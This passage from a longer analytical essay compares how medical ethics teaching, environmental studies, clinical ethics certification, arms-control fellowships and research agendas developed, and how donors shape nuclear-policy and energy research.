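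In 19 of the 26 studies, the teaching made a statistically significant difference to something the researchers measured. But most studies relied on questionnaires, often ones the researchers had devised, and many participants were volunteers. Only five studies described assigning people at random. Eight followed up months or years later. The benefit had lasted in four of these and disappeared in three, and the results were mixed in one. All four studies that found no effect had measured attitudes or behaviour. Moreira and colleagues call the evidence for a positive impact weak.

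The lessons that students take from watching senior doctors on the wards, which educators call the hidden curriculum, may also undo what they learn in class. In one survey that Lakhan and colleagues cite, almost half the students said they had been pressured to act unethically, and 62 per cent of those near the end of their training felt that their ethical principles had badly eroded or disappeared. These answers depend on memory and self-judgement, but they make it hard to assume that a required first-year course governs how doctors act years later.

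*Does teaching medical ethics ensure good knowledge, attitude, and reported practice?* recounts the physician Edmund Pellegrino's 1989 reply to doubts about whether ethics teaching changes doctors' behaviour. Pellegrino conceded that evidence of such an effect was generally lacking, but said nobody had good evidence that teaching biochemistry improved medical practice either. This is a fair answer to anyone who would drop only ethics from the curriculum, but it doesn't help someone who hopes a course will prevent a particular kind of harm and wants to know whether it does.

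### Environmental studies without an agreed core

Environmental studies programmes multiplied even though the field had no dominant textbook and no accreditor with a comparable hold on colleges. *Interdisciplinary Environmental Education on the Nation's Campuses* (Vincent 2010) reports a 2007 census that found 840 American programmes offering 1,183 degrees at 652 colleges and universities. Counts of more than a thousand programmes may be counts of degrees, as the figure of over 1,200 in Vincent's own summary seems to be. Two-thirds of the programmes began after 1991, long after the first Earth Day in 1970.

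Critics inside the field complained in 2011 that this growth had outpaced agreement about its purpose. They said that programmes had muddled goals and taught a hodgepodge of disciplines, each with its own methods, which students were left to connect. They also said that students chose from a wide range of courses with no clear reason why those courses made up an education. As a result, the critics argued, graduates knew something about many environmental problems but had little training in solving one.

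In 1998 the conservation biologist Michael Soulé and his colleague Daniel Press argued that environmental studies lacked a coherent identity and risked giving students a broad but shallow education. Michael Maniates and John Whissel replied two years later, in an article subtitled "The Sky Is Not Falling", that the field's variety was not a crisis.

Vincent, who had published on the same question with Will Focht in 2009, helps sort out the disagreement. In a survey of 260 programmes, Vincent found three broad views of what the curriculum is for. Some programmes train environmental scientists, who use the natural sciences to understand a problem as a system. Others focus on policy and government, to produce policy specialists and well-informed citizens. A third approach, adaptive management, trains people to bring different parties together and work out practical solutions.

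Vincent also identifies ten components that the programmes share, five of knowledge and five of skill. These are so broad that two programmes could include all ten and have almost no courses in common. One component covers the whole natural-science foundation, and another covers business practices, technology and the built environment. The council of environmental deans that commissioned the study was also introducing a service to help programme leaders compare their curricula, so it had some interest in finding order among them.

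If colleges are training people for different jobs, Maniates and Whissel are right that variety between colleges is not in itself a fault. The complaint about shallow study is stronger when it concerns a single student, who may study a little of everything without getting good at any of it. Variety also causes trouble when a degree's name does not show what kind of training the student received. About 44 per cent of the degree programmes were called environmental science or sciences and 25 per cent environmental studies, while the rest had names ranging from "Watershed Science" to "Environmental Dynamics". Vincent acknowledges that employers and students may not understand what graduates of these programmes can do.

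Students enrolled anyway. The University of Michigan's programme opened with 35 students in 2003 and had 500 by 2010. A field can evidently grow without an agreed curriculum, at least while colleges can assemble programmes from the teachers they already have.

### Certifying ethics consultants

A clinical ethics consultant advises patients, families and hospital staff who face or disagree about a hard decision, such as whether to withdraw life support. The main hospital accreditor requires hospitals to have some way of dealing with these conflicts but does not specify who should do the work. Doctors, nurses, chaplains, social workers, lawyers and philosophers all do it, many alongside another job.

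Klugman writes in *Certifying Clinical Ethics* that the certificate took nearly a decade of effort. The first national standards for consultants came before that effort. A task force published them in 1998 as *Core Competencies for Health Care Ethics Consultation*, which set out the knowledge and skills a consultant should have. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's main professional body in the United States, issued a second edition in 2011. Not everyone welcomed certification. The sociologist Charles Bosk subtitled a 2003 chapter on licensing and certification "What Part of 'No!' Was So Hard to Understand?"

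*More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020) describes an early method of assessment in which consultants submitted portfolios of their cases and trained raters evaluated them. ASBH later chose an examination. In 2017 it carried out a role delineation study to establish what consultants do in their jobs, so that the questions could cover it. The programme opened in 2018 and awards the title Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C). Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of experience in clinical ethics over the previous four years, according to Baylor College of Medicine, and must pass a 110-question multiple-choice test.

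Few ethics consultants have become certified. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reports that, early on, the commission that runs the programme had received 225 applications and certified 209 people. By June 2023 it had certified 779 of the more than 27,000 people who do ethics consultations in American hospitals, according to *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023). The public directory listed 1,010 certified consultants in August 2026, still under 4 per cent of that total. The share must be higher among full-time ethicists, since a doctor who sits in on a few cases a year has little reason to take an examination.

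Supporters of certification argue mainly that patients need protection. A family deciding whether to let someone die cannot check the ethics consultant's competence, and almost everyone else who advises them in the hospital has a credential. In Relias Media's *Certification Now Possible for Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Felicia Cohn, who chaired the certification commission, calls the programme the first "to identify and assess a national standard" for this work. Daniel Davis, a founding member of the commission, accepts that the standard is imperfect but says that "if we waited to get it just right, we'd never start", and thinks other health professions began the same way.

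The deepest objection is that ethics expertise does not exist. *Being Sensible About Ethics Expertise* (2016) discusses Giles Scofield's view that consultants' claims to expertise "cannot be true in a pluralistic, democratic society". Scofield reasons that because people in such a society may choose their own values so long as they do not harm others, no one can be an expert on what another person ought to value. A certificate in ethics would then attest to knowledge that its holder cannot have.

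Defenders can answer that a consultant can learn much of the job, including what the law allows, how to lead a meeting of frightened relatives, and how to spot when two doctors who think they are arguing about ethics are arguing about a prognosis. An examination can test some of this. The disagreement is therefore about whether the consultant is a mediator or a moral authority, and Scofield's objection is much stronger against a moral authority. But a patient who sees "certified" next to "ethics" may well assume moral authority, whatever the examiners intended.

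Other critics fear that certification will close or divide the field. Klugman called the launch a big step towards professionalization in a piece subtitled "Fracturing Bioethics". The certificate covers hospital consultation, only one part of bioethicists' work, and offers little to someone who writes about genetics policy or teaches philosophy. Many consultants also regard their mixed backgrounds as a strength. The bachelor's degree requirement is modest, but the 400 hours could keep people out, because a newcomer needs a hospital's cooperation to get them.

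### Does the certificate guard quality or jobs?

Credentials can keep incompetent people out of a line of work and protect those already in it from competition. HEC-C does a little to keep out incompetent people and, so far, hardly anything to limit competition.

The HEC-C's design compares well with that of a similarly named credential, the Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant (HCEC-C). The American Institute of Health Care Professionals, a private education company, now offers the HCEC-C. Candidates normally take five online courses, each with an open-book final examination, according to the institute's *Health Care Ethics Consulting Certification Information*. Ellen Fox found in *One Letter Apart* that the institute required no practice hours at the start, while the HEC-C has independent accreditation, a separate examination and a formally set passing score. Fox holds the HEC-C and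 has long argued for standards of this kind, but anyone can check these differences.

A well-made written examination can still miss what matters most in the job, such as handling a family that has stopped speaking to the surgeon. The old portfolios came closer to testing this, though they also relied on raters' judgement. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that people become expert when they get reliable feedback, and ethics services would have to build ways of getting it. A surgeon usually finds out whether the patient recovered, but an ethicist who advised a family to stop treatment may never learn whether the advice was good, and neither will the people who wrote the examination. HEC-C can screen out people without basic knowledge or experience, but it is therefore a weak guide to who has good judgement.

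The evidence on jobs comes from two surveys, and both probably over-represent people with a strong interest in the profession. In late 2022 an ASBH task force surveyed 134 holders of the HEC-C certificate. About half said their employer had paid some or all of the fees, but only 10 per cent had received a raise or a promotion. Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023), in *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, surveyed 133 consultants in autumn 2020, when the programme was two years old. After they adjusted for experience and whether someone had a medical doctorate, holding the certificate did not predict higher pay.

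Paid consultants in that survey were 2.83 times as likely as unpaid ones to have the certificate or plan to get it within a year. Certification may lead to paid work, but it is at least as plausible that paid work leads to certification, because someone who does ethics for a living has more reason to take the examination and is more likely to have an employer who will pay for it.

The certificate has no legal force. Fox notes that clinical ethics consultants generally need no licence and that no dedicated board regulates who may use the title. Employers decide how much a title counts. Some hospitals have begun to write "HEC-C preferred" in job advertisements, and according to Chris Feudtner, who chaired the commission in 2023, some health systems that did not previously advertise posts for ethicists now do. If that continues, the certificate may create jobs before it limits who can hold them.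 Feudtner hopes to persuade hospitals that they need certified consultants and must staff the service like any other.

A firm requirement would be hardest on the people who now do the work unpaid. About a quarter of Wasserman and colleagues' respondents received no pay for consultation, and doctors were overrepresented among them. Some would take the examination, but others would presumably stop consulting, and hospitals would have to pay someone else or do without. Patients might get better advice, or they might get less of it. Wasserman and colleagues nonetheless suggest that professional bodies should seek support from regulators or outside funders, because relying on the goodwill of each hospital's leaders has worked in some places and failed in others. A rule from the hospitals' accreditor would turn a voluntary mark of competence into something much closer to control over the work.

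A rule of that kind does not guarantee jobs for specialists. Accreditors required medical schools to teach ethics but did not require the teachers to be ethicists. Of the 210 instructors identified in the 2008 survey, fewer than half had published anything on bioethics since 1990. Publication is a crude test of whether someone can teach, but the figure suggests that schools gave much of the teaching to staff whose main interests were in other fields.

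### Fellowships and degrees

Arms control never developed an examination for its experts. A fellowship at a well-known centre partly served the same purpose, because an official who knew nothing about a young physicist could see that someone like Paul Doty or Wolfgang Panofsky had chosen the physicist for a place. AI safety's training fellowships can provide a similar signal. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, gave CISAC a grant to bring in mid-career scientists to work on international security. They already had scientific credentials, but they gained time to learn a second subject and got to know people who worked on it.

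A centre can assess a fellow far more thoroughly than any multiple-choice test can, because it sees a year or two of the person's work, and colleagues can say afterwards whether they would trust the fellow's advice. But only a small circle of people makes the judgement. A centre run by people who favour negotiated arms limits may struggle to see promise in someone who thinks such limits are a mistake, and an applicant it rejects has no published standard to appeal to. No one legally needs a fellowship to work in the field, but when there are only a few centres, their choices can affect whose views are heard. It is hard to say how much the title itself helped fellows, since the centres chose people who were likely to do well anyway.

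In environmental work the main credential is the degree. Some tasks, such as signing off engineering plans, require a licence, but no general licence separates environmental professionals from everyone else. Colleges could therefore create degrees freely and compete for students, but graduates have to explain to each employer what they studied. Vincent quotes a federal Department of Labor forecast that the number of posts for environmental scientists and specialists would grow by 28 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Employers could fill these posts with graduates of environmental programmes, but could just as well hire chemists or geologists.

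## How research agendas changed

An agenda narrows when researchers stop asking unanswered questions that were once central to their field. Other changes can look like narrowing. Researchers may drop a question because they have settled it, as bioethicists no longer argue over whether doctors may experiment on patients without telling them. They may also take up new questions, so that the old ones fill a smaller share of the journals even though just as many people still work on them. And people may still discuss a question in magazines, churches or philosophy departments after it disappears from government reports, so anyone who claims that an agenda narrowed has to specify where.

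### From ends to means in bioethics

The best-known claim of this kind concerns bioethics. In *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, the sociologist John Evans begins in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when scientists thought they were close to cloning people, changing human genes and controlling minds. The public still regarded theologians as the authorities on the ethics of such work. No government commission yet existed to give advice, so theologians and scientists argued in public. They argued about ends, such as whether genetic engineering should aim for human health, economic efficiency or the perfection of the species. Evans calls a debate about which ends to pursue "thick", and a debate about the best means to ends already taken as given "thin".

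Government then became the main audience for ethical argument. Theologians had begun to put their case in secular language by the early 1970s, but they still asked what a human being is and what medicine is for. Soon the government had commissions, the National Institutes of Health had ethics policies, and universities across the country had institutional review boards, which decide whether an experiment on people may go ahead. Board members have to approve or reject particular experiments and do not want to discuss what a human being is. Evans thinks they want general rules that someone else has already settled. In *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (2000), he adds that Western governments encourage making decisions in a way that people far from the case can understand and check.

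Officials also needed reasons that looked neutral. A policy binds everyone, including people who reject the religion or philosophy behind it, so it is easier to defend if the whole public seems to share its goals. Some people at the time thought this way. *Bioethics in the Public Forum* lists objections its author had heard, among them that religious ethicists have no place in public policy and that bringing ethics into policy imposes one set of values on everyone else.

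Principlism met both needs. It offered a short list of principles that a committee could weigh, and its supporters said the principles came from a "common morality" that people already shared. Federal rules made a similar list binding for research on human subjects, and a university that ignored it could lose its federal research money. People who wanted to argue about ends had less and less to contribute in these settings, and a new profession of bioethicists grew up that took the ends as given. Evans thinks theologians left for this reason, not because they talked about God. A secular philosopher who wanted to reopen the question of ends would have had the same trouble.

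The question of whether doctors should edit the genes of embryos has a thick version and a thin one. The thick version is about what parents and doctors should want for a child. It includes whether medicine should only cure disease or also make people taller, cleverer or more productive, and whether parents who had picked their child's traits would love the child on different terms. In the thin version, the aim is assumed to be preventing disease while avoiding harm and respecting the parents' choices. A committee then asks how often the editing damages other genes, whether screening embryos would achieve the same result at less risk, and whether the parents understood the consent form. Experiments and surveys can answer most of these thin questions but can't settle the thick ones, so a committee with a deadline has a good reason to avoid the thick ones.

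In 1978 the theologian James Gustafson wrote that many religious ethicists had begun to take their problems from scientists. He thought that asking whether to cut the power to a particular patient's respirator was "not utterly dissimilar" to asking whether carpenters' helpers in Kansas City should get $8.20 or $8.55 an hour. Both questions leave only a calculation to do, because someone has already decided what matters.

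A thin debate can still end in a refusal. Evans (2014), in *Response to Callahan and Winslade*, claims that with the current version of principlism it is "logically impossible to say no to anything", but a review board can reject a dangerous experiment because it would do harm. The claim is more plausible for a safe technology that people choose freely. Of the four principles, justice alone would then give an obvious reason to refuse it, if only the rich could afford it.

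### Evidence from the genetic engineering debate

Evans's main evidence comes from *Playing God?*, a study of the debate over human genetic engineering that began as a doctoral dissertation. It combines a systematic analysis of the literature from 1958 to 1995 with texts and interviews from two commissions, one from the government and one from the United Methodist Church. The book version divides the literature into four periods with similar numbers of publications and uses citation patterns to identify who was allied with whom.

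At first scientists dominated the debate about genetic research, and some of them hoped to improve the human species. In the mid-1960s theologians challenged these aims and alarmed the public, and legislators considered laws to limit some of the research. According to Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, the scientists began to say that their only goal was therapy, and they lobbied against regulation. They also proposed government advisory bodies, because these would lack a regulator's powers (Lammers 2002, *Squelching moral debate*). Bioethicists joined these bodies, where the debate turned to whether particular techniques served ends that the members already accepted.

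The clearest example is a government commission's response, in the early 1980s, to theologians who objected that genetic engineers were "playing God". The commission concluded that this was really a concern about safety, which falls under the principle of non-maleficence. Evans calls this "transmutation". The commission took a minor part of the objection that matched an accepted principle and treated it as the whole. A good safety record would not reassure someone who thought people should not make such decisions at all.

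The commission may have had a better reason for this than Evans allows. Juho Ritola, in a review also titled *Playing God?*, points out that "playing God" is very hard to define. It could mean any interference with nature, which everyone does daily, or only supernatural acts, which nobody can perform. Safety was at least a concern that the members could state clearly, though they could have asked the theologians what else they meant.

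Evans's preliminary findings also suggested that secular arguments often used by religious people lost ground along with religious ones, including deontological arguments, which treat some acts as wrong whatever their consequences. This supports the view that religious arguments faded because they were about ends, rather than because they were religious. Ritola objects that Evans in several places seems to equate thick argument with deontology and thin argument with weighing consequences. Someone who judges acts by their consequences can still argue about which consequences are worth wanting. If equating them this way influenced how Evans classified the texts, part of the apparent thinning could be a change in which moral theories were fashionable.

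Wolpe, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the more damaging objection that Evans counts only people who argue thinly as bioethicists. This excludes the theologians Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of their field, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush chose to chair a national bioethics council. Evans later accepted that his definition excludes even Daniel Callahan, the co-founder of the Hastings Center, but defended it as a stipulation that is "only more or less useful". The definition makes it true by construction that bioethicists argue thinly. The finding about government commissions is more secure, because it depends on what the commissions wrote and not on whether their members count as bioethicists.

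*Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine* (Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki, 2022) offers a check that does not rely on Evans's categories. It used software to sort 19,448 texts from seven leading journals into topics by which words tend to appear together. Topics concerned with patients, research subjects, professionals and institutions made up 39.5 per cent of the material, slightly more than the 37.9 per cent for all other subjects combined. Between 1976–85 and 2011–20, the philosophy of medicine shrank to 56 per cent of its earlier share, and history fell from 3.26 per cent to 0.46 per cent.

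The seven journals almost certainly published more texts on the philosophy of medicine after 2010 than in the 1970s and 1980s combined, even though its share fell, because they published about three times as many texts overall. The share for human enhancement, the use of medicine to improve healthy people, rose from 0.03 to 0.97 per cent, and enhancement is close to what scientists and theologians were arguing about in the 1960s. The study gives little support to the idea that academic bioethicists stopped discussing large questions, but it cannot settle the matter, because a paper about enhancement may discuss only safety, and because the comparison begins after theologians had already changed how they argued.

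Bioethics may have lost a more specific question, which is what suffering means. *Good Without God* argues that the field grew out of concern for patients and research subjects who suffered needlessly, yet has left inquiry into the nature of suffering to religion. It quotes the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, who was surprised by how many professional books on ethics have no index entry for "suffering." But explaining what suffering means is a different task from preventing needless suffering, and only prevention was clearly central when the field began.

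### Shared principles in a plural society

Many bioethicists welcome the change that Evans describes. People who disagree about God, the soul and the purpose of life still have to agree on rules for hospitals and laboratories. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt hoped that bioethics could supply a "moral lingua franca" that people could use without adopting one another's moral vision. *The History of Bioethics* argues that establishing the field helped to quiet radical political criticism and push religious advice aside, but that both changes also made civic oversight of medical research possible.

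Wolpe makes the political case most directly. He suggests that a public commission in a liberal democracy should probably stay away from ultimate ends, because citizens ought to debate those in newspapers, from pulpits and around watercoolers. He adds that bioethicists constantly take part in those debates through articles, public talks and television.

Serving on a commission gives its members a further reason to prefer thin argument. In *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, Kaebnick (2017) recalls the philosopher John Arras, who served on President Obama's bioethics commission, remarking that it was hard for such a body not to "do paint-by-numbers ethics". Members can agree on general, uncontroversial principles, and procedural recommendations let them leave the harder points until a real case arises. The result can be what the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser calls a "bland and anemic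 bioethics". Kaebnick suggests suiting the method to the subject, so that a commission on research rules would aim for recommendations that officials can use, while one on human enhancement could explore the question in depth without seeking consensus.

Evans has moved closer to the critics. In the 2014 response he calls principlism "the best of the bad options" for hospitals, research and public policy. He would still ban it from "cultural bioethics", his name for the wider argument about what people should want from medicine. He does not think a government commission in a democracy can declare the public's values wrong. He and Wolpe therefore broadly agree that the argument about ends belongs mainly outside government.

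They still disagree about whether the public holds the four principles. Evans says that no one has established this, and he suspects that Americans hold other values too, such as the belief that access to health care should not depend on the class someone was born into. He wants social scientists to find out what the public values and bioethicists to work out what follows from it. If most people hold the four principles and little else, his objection to using them in policy largely fails. If not, officials have been basing policy on principles that only seemed neutral.

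Keeping ends out of official debate also caused political problems. A bioethicist who reviewed Evans's 2012 book for Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, writes that religious believers turned to activism when the profession did not listen to them, and that interest groups came to dominate arguments over issues such as embryonic stem cells. Not every government wanted thin advice. Lammers notes that Bush's commission included people who raised the kinds of question Evans thought were missing. Liberals attacked the commission fiercely, which suggests that an open debate about ends does not by itself make public policy less divisive.

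### Government, laboratories and lecture halls

Evans holds government chiefly responsible for the change. In his dissertation abstract, he attributes it to a shift from voluntary organizations to the state as the source of "financing and legitimacy" for bioethics. *The History and Future of Bioethics* describes the state's involvement as "subtle and slow". In Evans's account, scientists also played a large part, since they asked for the advisory commissions. Bioethicists in universities mostly produced what the state and scientists wanted.

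Universities had their own reasons to like the four principles, which suited the new required courses in medical ethics. *A Matter of Principles?*, a review in *First Things*, notes that the approach had considerable benefits for teaching. Lecturers would probably have welcomed those benefits even if no government commission had met.

Britain offers a partial test of whether official demand was enough to make the four principles dominant. Montgomery (2016), in *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*, shows that bioethics there entered public governance before it entered universities, and began inside existing professional bodies instead of new academic centres. Few people in Britain call themselves professional bioethicists. British officials needed ethical advice too, but the four principles had to share the field with continental European ideas about personhood, solidarity and dignity. The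 American centres, which had people working full-time on a common method, therefore probably contributed something that government demand did not. The test is partial because British officials in the 1970s mainly wanted ethics to help doctors make better decisions, and were less interested in having outsiders judge them.

### From disarmament to managed deterrence

The central question in arms control changed before the field had university centres. In the first years after Hiroshima, the main proposals were to abolish nuclear weapons or place them under international control. By 1960, when *Daedalus* published its special issue on arms control, many specialists were asking instead how two hostile states could keep such weapons without using them. Their answer relied on deterrence, in which neither side attacks because it expects the other to retaliate. Arms control would manage deterrence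 by limiting the weapons most likely to lead one side to strike first.

The older question survived in some places. Stanford's 1970 course had both "Arms Control" and "Disarmament" in its title, and the founders of Cornell's programme deliberately put "peace" in its name, while the other centres that the Ford Foundation supported preferred "international security". But the foundation's 1973 appropriation was for international security and arms control, and most of the new posts were in the fields it funded.

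Critics thought this a poor exchange. The agreements American and Soviet diplomats signed in the 1970s regulated the arms race without ending it, as the Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal complained in 1976, and each side went on to hold tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Arms controllers also faced opponents who thought the United States could win an unrestrained race and should not negotiate at all. Anyone trying to persuade a government under that pressure had good reason to defend modest limits and leave abolition for later.

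Defenders of arms control reply that limits were attainable, unlike abolition. In 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, but they never agreed on how to inspect it. Limits on large arsenals are easier to check than abolition, because a few hidden bombs make little difference when each side openly has thousands but could decide a war when no other country has any. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms-control theory, argued in 2009 that abolition could be dangerous even if no country cheated. Countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly, and in a crisis each would fear that another would rebuild first.

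This is a strong argument for negotiating limits first but a weaker one for leaving abolition unstudied. Researchers can study whether inspectors could find a hidden bomb and whether governments could make rebuilding slow and visible. If nobody does, that will be part of the reason abolition stays out of reach.

### MacArthur and "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers"

In 2007 four former senior American officials, including George Shultz and William Perry, called for a world without nuclear weapons, and President Obama endorsed the goal in Prague in 2009. At Cornell, Judith Reppy worked with Catherine Kelleher, another specialist in security policy, on a project about this goal, known as "Global Zero". The Carnegie Corporation paid for the first stage. Reppy and Kelleher organized a course in the Italian Alps and produced a book in 2011.

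In 2015 Reppy and Kelleher applied to the MacArthur Foundation for money to continue their work. By their account, the staff told them that they needed to change the focus from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". They would then have been studying how small arsenals could deter an attack without tempting anyone to strike first, instead of their original question of how states could get from a few weapons to none and stay there. The new project would still have been useful to people who wanted abolition, since the number of weapons has to become small before it can become zero.

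Their account is the only one of the conversation, and MacArthur's staff might have described it differently. Still, the account is unusually direct evidence of how an agenda can change, because it identifies the researchers, the funder, the question they proposed and the one they were told to study instead. The university did not ask for the change. Not all foundations refused the original question, since Carnegie had paid for work on it. In 2022 MacArthur itself paid for a research network on "rethinking nuclear deterrence", though it based the network at a Harvard project that had long worked mainly within the traditional theory.

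Government advisers started the larger shift from disarmament to arms control. Universities cannot have started it, because the *Daedalus* issue came out long before Ford paid for their centres. The centres later trained people to work on arms control, which probably made the shift last longer, since each group of fellows learned the subject from people who already approached it that way.

Disarmament moved to the edge of the field for decades but never disappeared, and university centres left some room for it. CISAC, the Stanford centre, lists Perry, Shultz and several of its own senior scholars, including its first two directors, as working towards the elimination of nuclear weapons. Most of them were eminent and near the end of their careers. A former secretary of defence could take up abolition and still be taken seriously, but a young fellow looking for a first job may not have been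 able to.

### Security centres after the Cold War

When the Cold War ended, security centres took up new questions. CISAC had concentrated on relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China, on arms control and proliferation, and on the technical side of security. In the 1990s its researchers began to study civil and regional wars, peacekeeping, peace settlements and the protection of existing nuclear weapons. In 1998 the centre replaced "Arms Control" in its name with "Cooperation". It added terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and later cybersecurity, migration and biosecurity. Its original course became "International Security in a Changing World".

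CISAC explains this as a response to new dangers. Civil wars did kill large numbers of people in the 1990s, while the risk of a deliberate Soviet attack had gone. Foundations were also changing direction, so a centre that wanted grants in 1995 had to propose more than arms control research. Ford turned from security to social justice and education at home. MacArthur's first director of peace programmes, Ruth Adams, had already encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to study security in the 1980s. After the Cold War, MacArthur extended its programme to sustainability, migration and refugees, and it paid for some of Cornell's work on ethnic conflict.

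The university may have encouraged the change too. Many more undergraduates are curious about war and terrorism than want to specialize in missile treaties. In 2000 CISAC started an undergraduate honours programme in international security studies. A broad subject is easier to teach to many students, and it gives a centre a reason to exist when its original problem seems less urgent.

CISAC's researchers kept studying nuclear proliferation as the centre took on other subjects. But a centre that adds subjects faster than it adds people will have fewer people working on each. A donor who paid for work on nuclear war could find twenty years later that the centre is thriving but most of its staff study something else.

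### Reform and solvency in environmental studies

Environmental studies barely existed as a field outside colleges, so there is no earlier agenda to compare with the one it had inside them. The founders of the late 1960s and early 1970s wanted students to reflect deeply on ethics and even on spiritual matters, and to learn enough science to solve the worst environmental problems. Many also hoped to transform American society. But they worked in colleges that had to attract students, please donors and balance their budgets. Davey argues that the programmes involved compromise from the start and "embodied" this tension.

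Northland College is the best evidence that moral and financial motives can arise together. Its leaders created an environmental curriculum partly because they needed tuition, so money was a motive from the start, and the college then made environmental education central to its identity. Davey also studied Wisconsin and Hope College, an evangelical Christian college in Michigan, and spoke to more than seventy people. This research shows how the tension between the two motives works on particular campuses, but not how common it is.

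David Orr, a professor at Oberlin College in Ohio, thinks colleges could resolve it. He complains that students hear about global responsibility at institutions that often spend and invest irresponsibly, and that they learn hypocrisy and despair from the contrast. He led a campaign for a building at Oberlin that recycles its waste water and produces more energy than it uses, and he wants whole institutions to live up to their ideals in the same way. Davey admires this but asks whose ideals a college would adopt, since the people on any campus disagree about what they value. An evangelical student at Hope and a secular activist at Madison may both care about rivers, but for different reasons.

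Davey thinks the tension can produce inventive teaching when people face it openly. When they ignore it, they tend either to settle for uncontroversial but superficial solutions or to split into hostile camps, and some students end up confused or desolate about what they can do. Davey's claim about where the tension came from is better supported than any claim that it removed particular questions from the curriculum. A programme might well come to prefer recycling schemes to questions about economic growth or the college's own investments, but to show that this happened, someone would have to compare what the programmes taught in 1970 with what they taught decades later.

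The university is more responsible for how the research agenda changed in environmental studies than in bioethics or arms control. Davey blames the way colleges divide knowledge among specialists and separate intellectual training from moral and spiritual education. A chemist can teach students how a pesticide moves through a river, and an economist can estimate what a ban would cost, but neither has the job of asking how people ought to live alongside the river. The most important funders were often students and their parents. MacArthur's staff reportedly told people which question to study. Students and parents did not, but a college that depended on their tuition had to offer something they would choose.

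## Money and independence

Independence is the freedom to publish conclusions that a funder, an employer or a government dislikes. It is different from neutrality, which means taking no side. The Cornell physicists and political scientists who studied the American air war in Indochina were not neutral, because they opposed the war. But they worked from open sources and did not need the government's permission to publish. American military academies were still assigning their book in the twenty-first century. An analyst with no strong opinion about nuclear weapons may be neutral without being independent, if he or she leaves out whatever would annoy the ministry that pays for the work.

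Donors can usually influence research without giving orders. They can pay for posts at institutions whose staff already share their outlook, which makes it harder for people with other views to find work. They can also fund some questions and not others, as MacArthur's staff did in 2015 when they asked for a study of small nuclear arsenals instead of disarmament. Researchers who want a grant renewed may soften a conclusion or avoid a subject. A university can stop donors from editing a report by forbidding them to read drafts, but that rule does not affect whom a centre hires or which subjects its staff avoid.

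### Nuclear policy and its donors

Some of the most direct evidence comes from foreign-policy think tanks, most of which are not part of universities. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied 45 of them in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). Their aim was to test Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka's claim that institutions supporting the existing nuclear order get money and influence while those that question it do not.

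Egeland and Pelopidas combined the top 40 institutions for foreign policy and the top 40 for defence from a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which gave them 53 in all. They dropped seven that disclosed too little about their donors and one that worked only on corruption and transparency. They then searched the published donor lists of the rest for companies that build or maintain nuclear-weapon systems, and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. Some of these governments, such as Norway's and Japan's, have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's.

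They found that 58 per cent of the think tanks took money from such companies, 91 per cent from such governments and 56 per cent from both. They conclude that all 45 took money from one or the other, but the percentages imply that only 42 did, perhaps because some of the institutes belong to governments and do not list them as donors. Eleven nuclear-weapons companies gave between $1.6 million and $3.6 million in 2018 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which was first in the defence ranking.

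The near-universal result is less striking than it sounds, because the definition covers most of the rich democracies that pay for foreign-policy research, and even a small grant from the Dutch foreign ministry counts. The survey also can't show what difference the money made, because almost every think tank took it, which leaves no useful comparison group.

The evidence of an effect comes from interviews with nine current or former think-tank staff and four people who had managed grants for donors. Seven or eight of the nine admitted to censoring themselves. A former senior researcher said a director had cancelled a project because its main funder objected. Another said a think tank had to close after its largest donor, a government that relied on an ally's nuclear weapons, withdrew its money over critical work on deterrence. The grant manager for a defence contractor said the company hoped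 recipients would hesitate before contradicting its interests.

Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that their thirteen interviewees are not a representative sample, and analysts with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The grant managers' evidence is harder to dismiss, because they gave an unflattering account of their own side's motives. The interviews show that donors sometimes use money to discourage criticism and that analysts notice, but not how often this happens or how much more varied nuclear policy research would be with other donors.

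In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary for general readers, Egeland and Pelopidas put less weight on censorship than on donors' power to choose which groups and questions to fund. An analyst who sincerely believes in deterrence needs no pressure to defend it. If donors mostly fund people with that belief, the field will lean towards it even if everyone writes honestly.

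The study suggests that a field cannot protect its independence just by staying out of universities, but it does not show that professors do better. Egeland and Pelopidas chose to study think tanks partly because universities disclose less about their donors. But one analyst was somewhat reassured that their main funder could not easily withdraw its money, which is a point in favour of permanent posts and endowments. The interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought it increased intellectual freedom, while another said that an analyst with many donors had to water down an argument until it offended none of them.

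Pelopidas directs a nuclear research programme at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. The programme refuses money from those with a stake in nuclear weapons and from antinuclear activists. The European Research Council, a public body, paid for the think-tank study. Pelopidas therefore has some interest in concluding that other people's funding is a problem. But the programme shows that a university group can do this work without money from either side, at least where a research council will pay for it.

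### University energy centres and natural gas

University centres can also depend on companies with a stake in their conclusions. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, compared 26 energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, classified by how much they seemed to depend on fossil-fuel companies. They scored the tone of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources, using VADER, a program that rates text from a list of positive and negative words.

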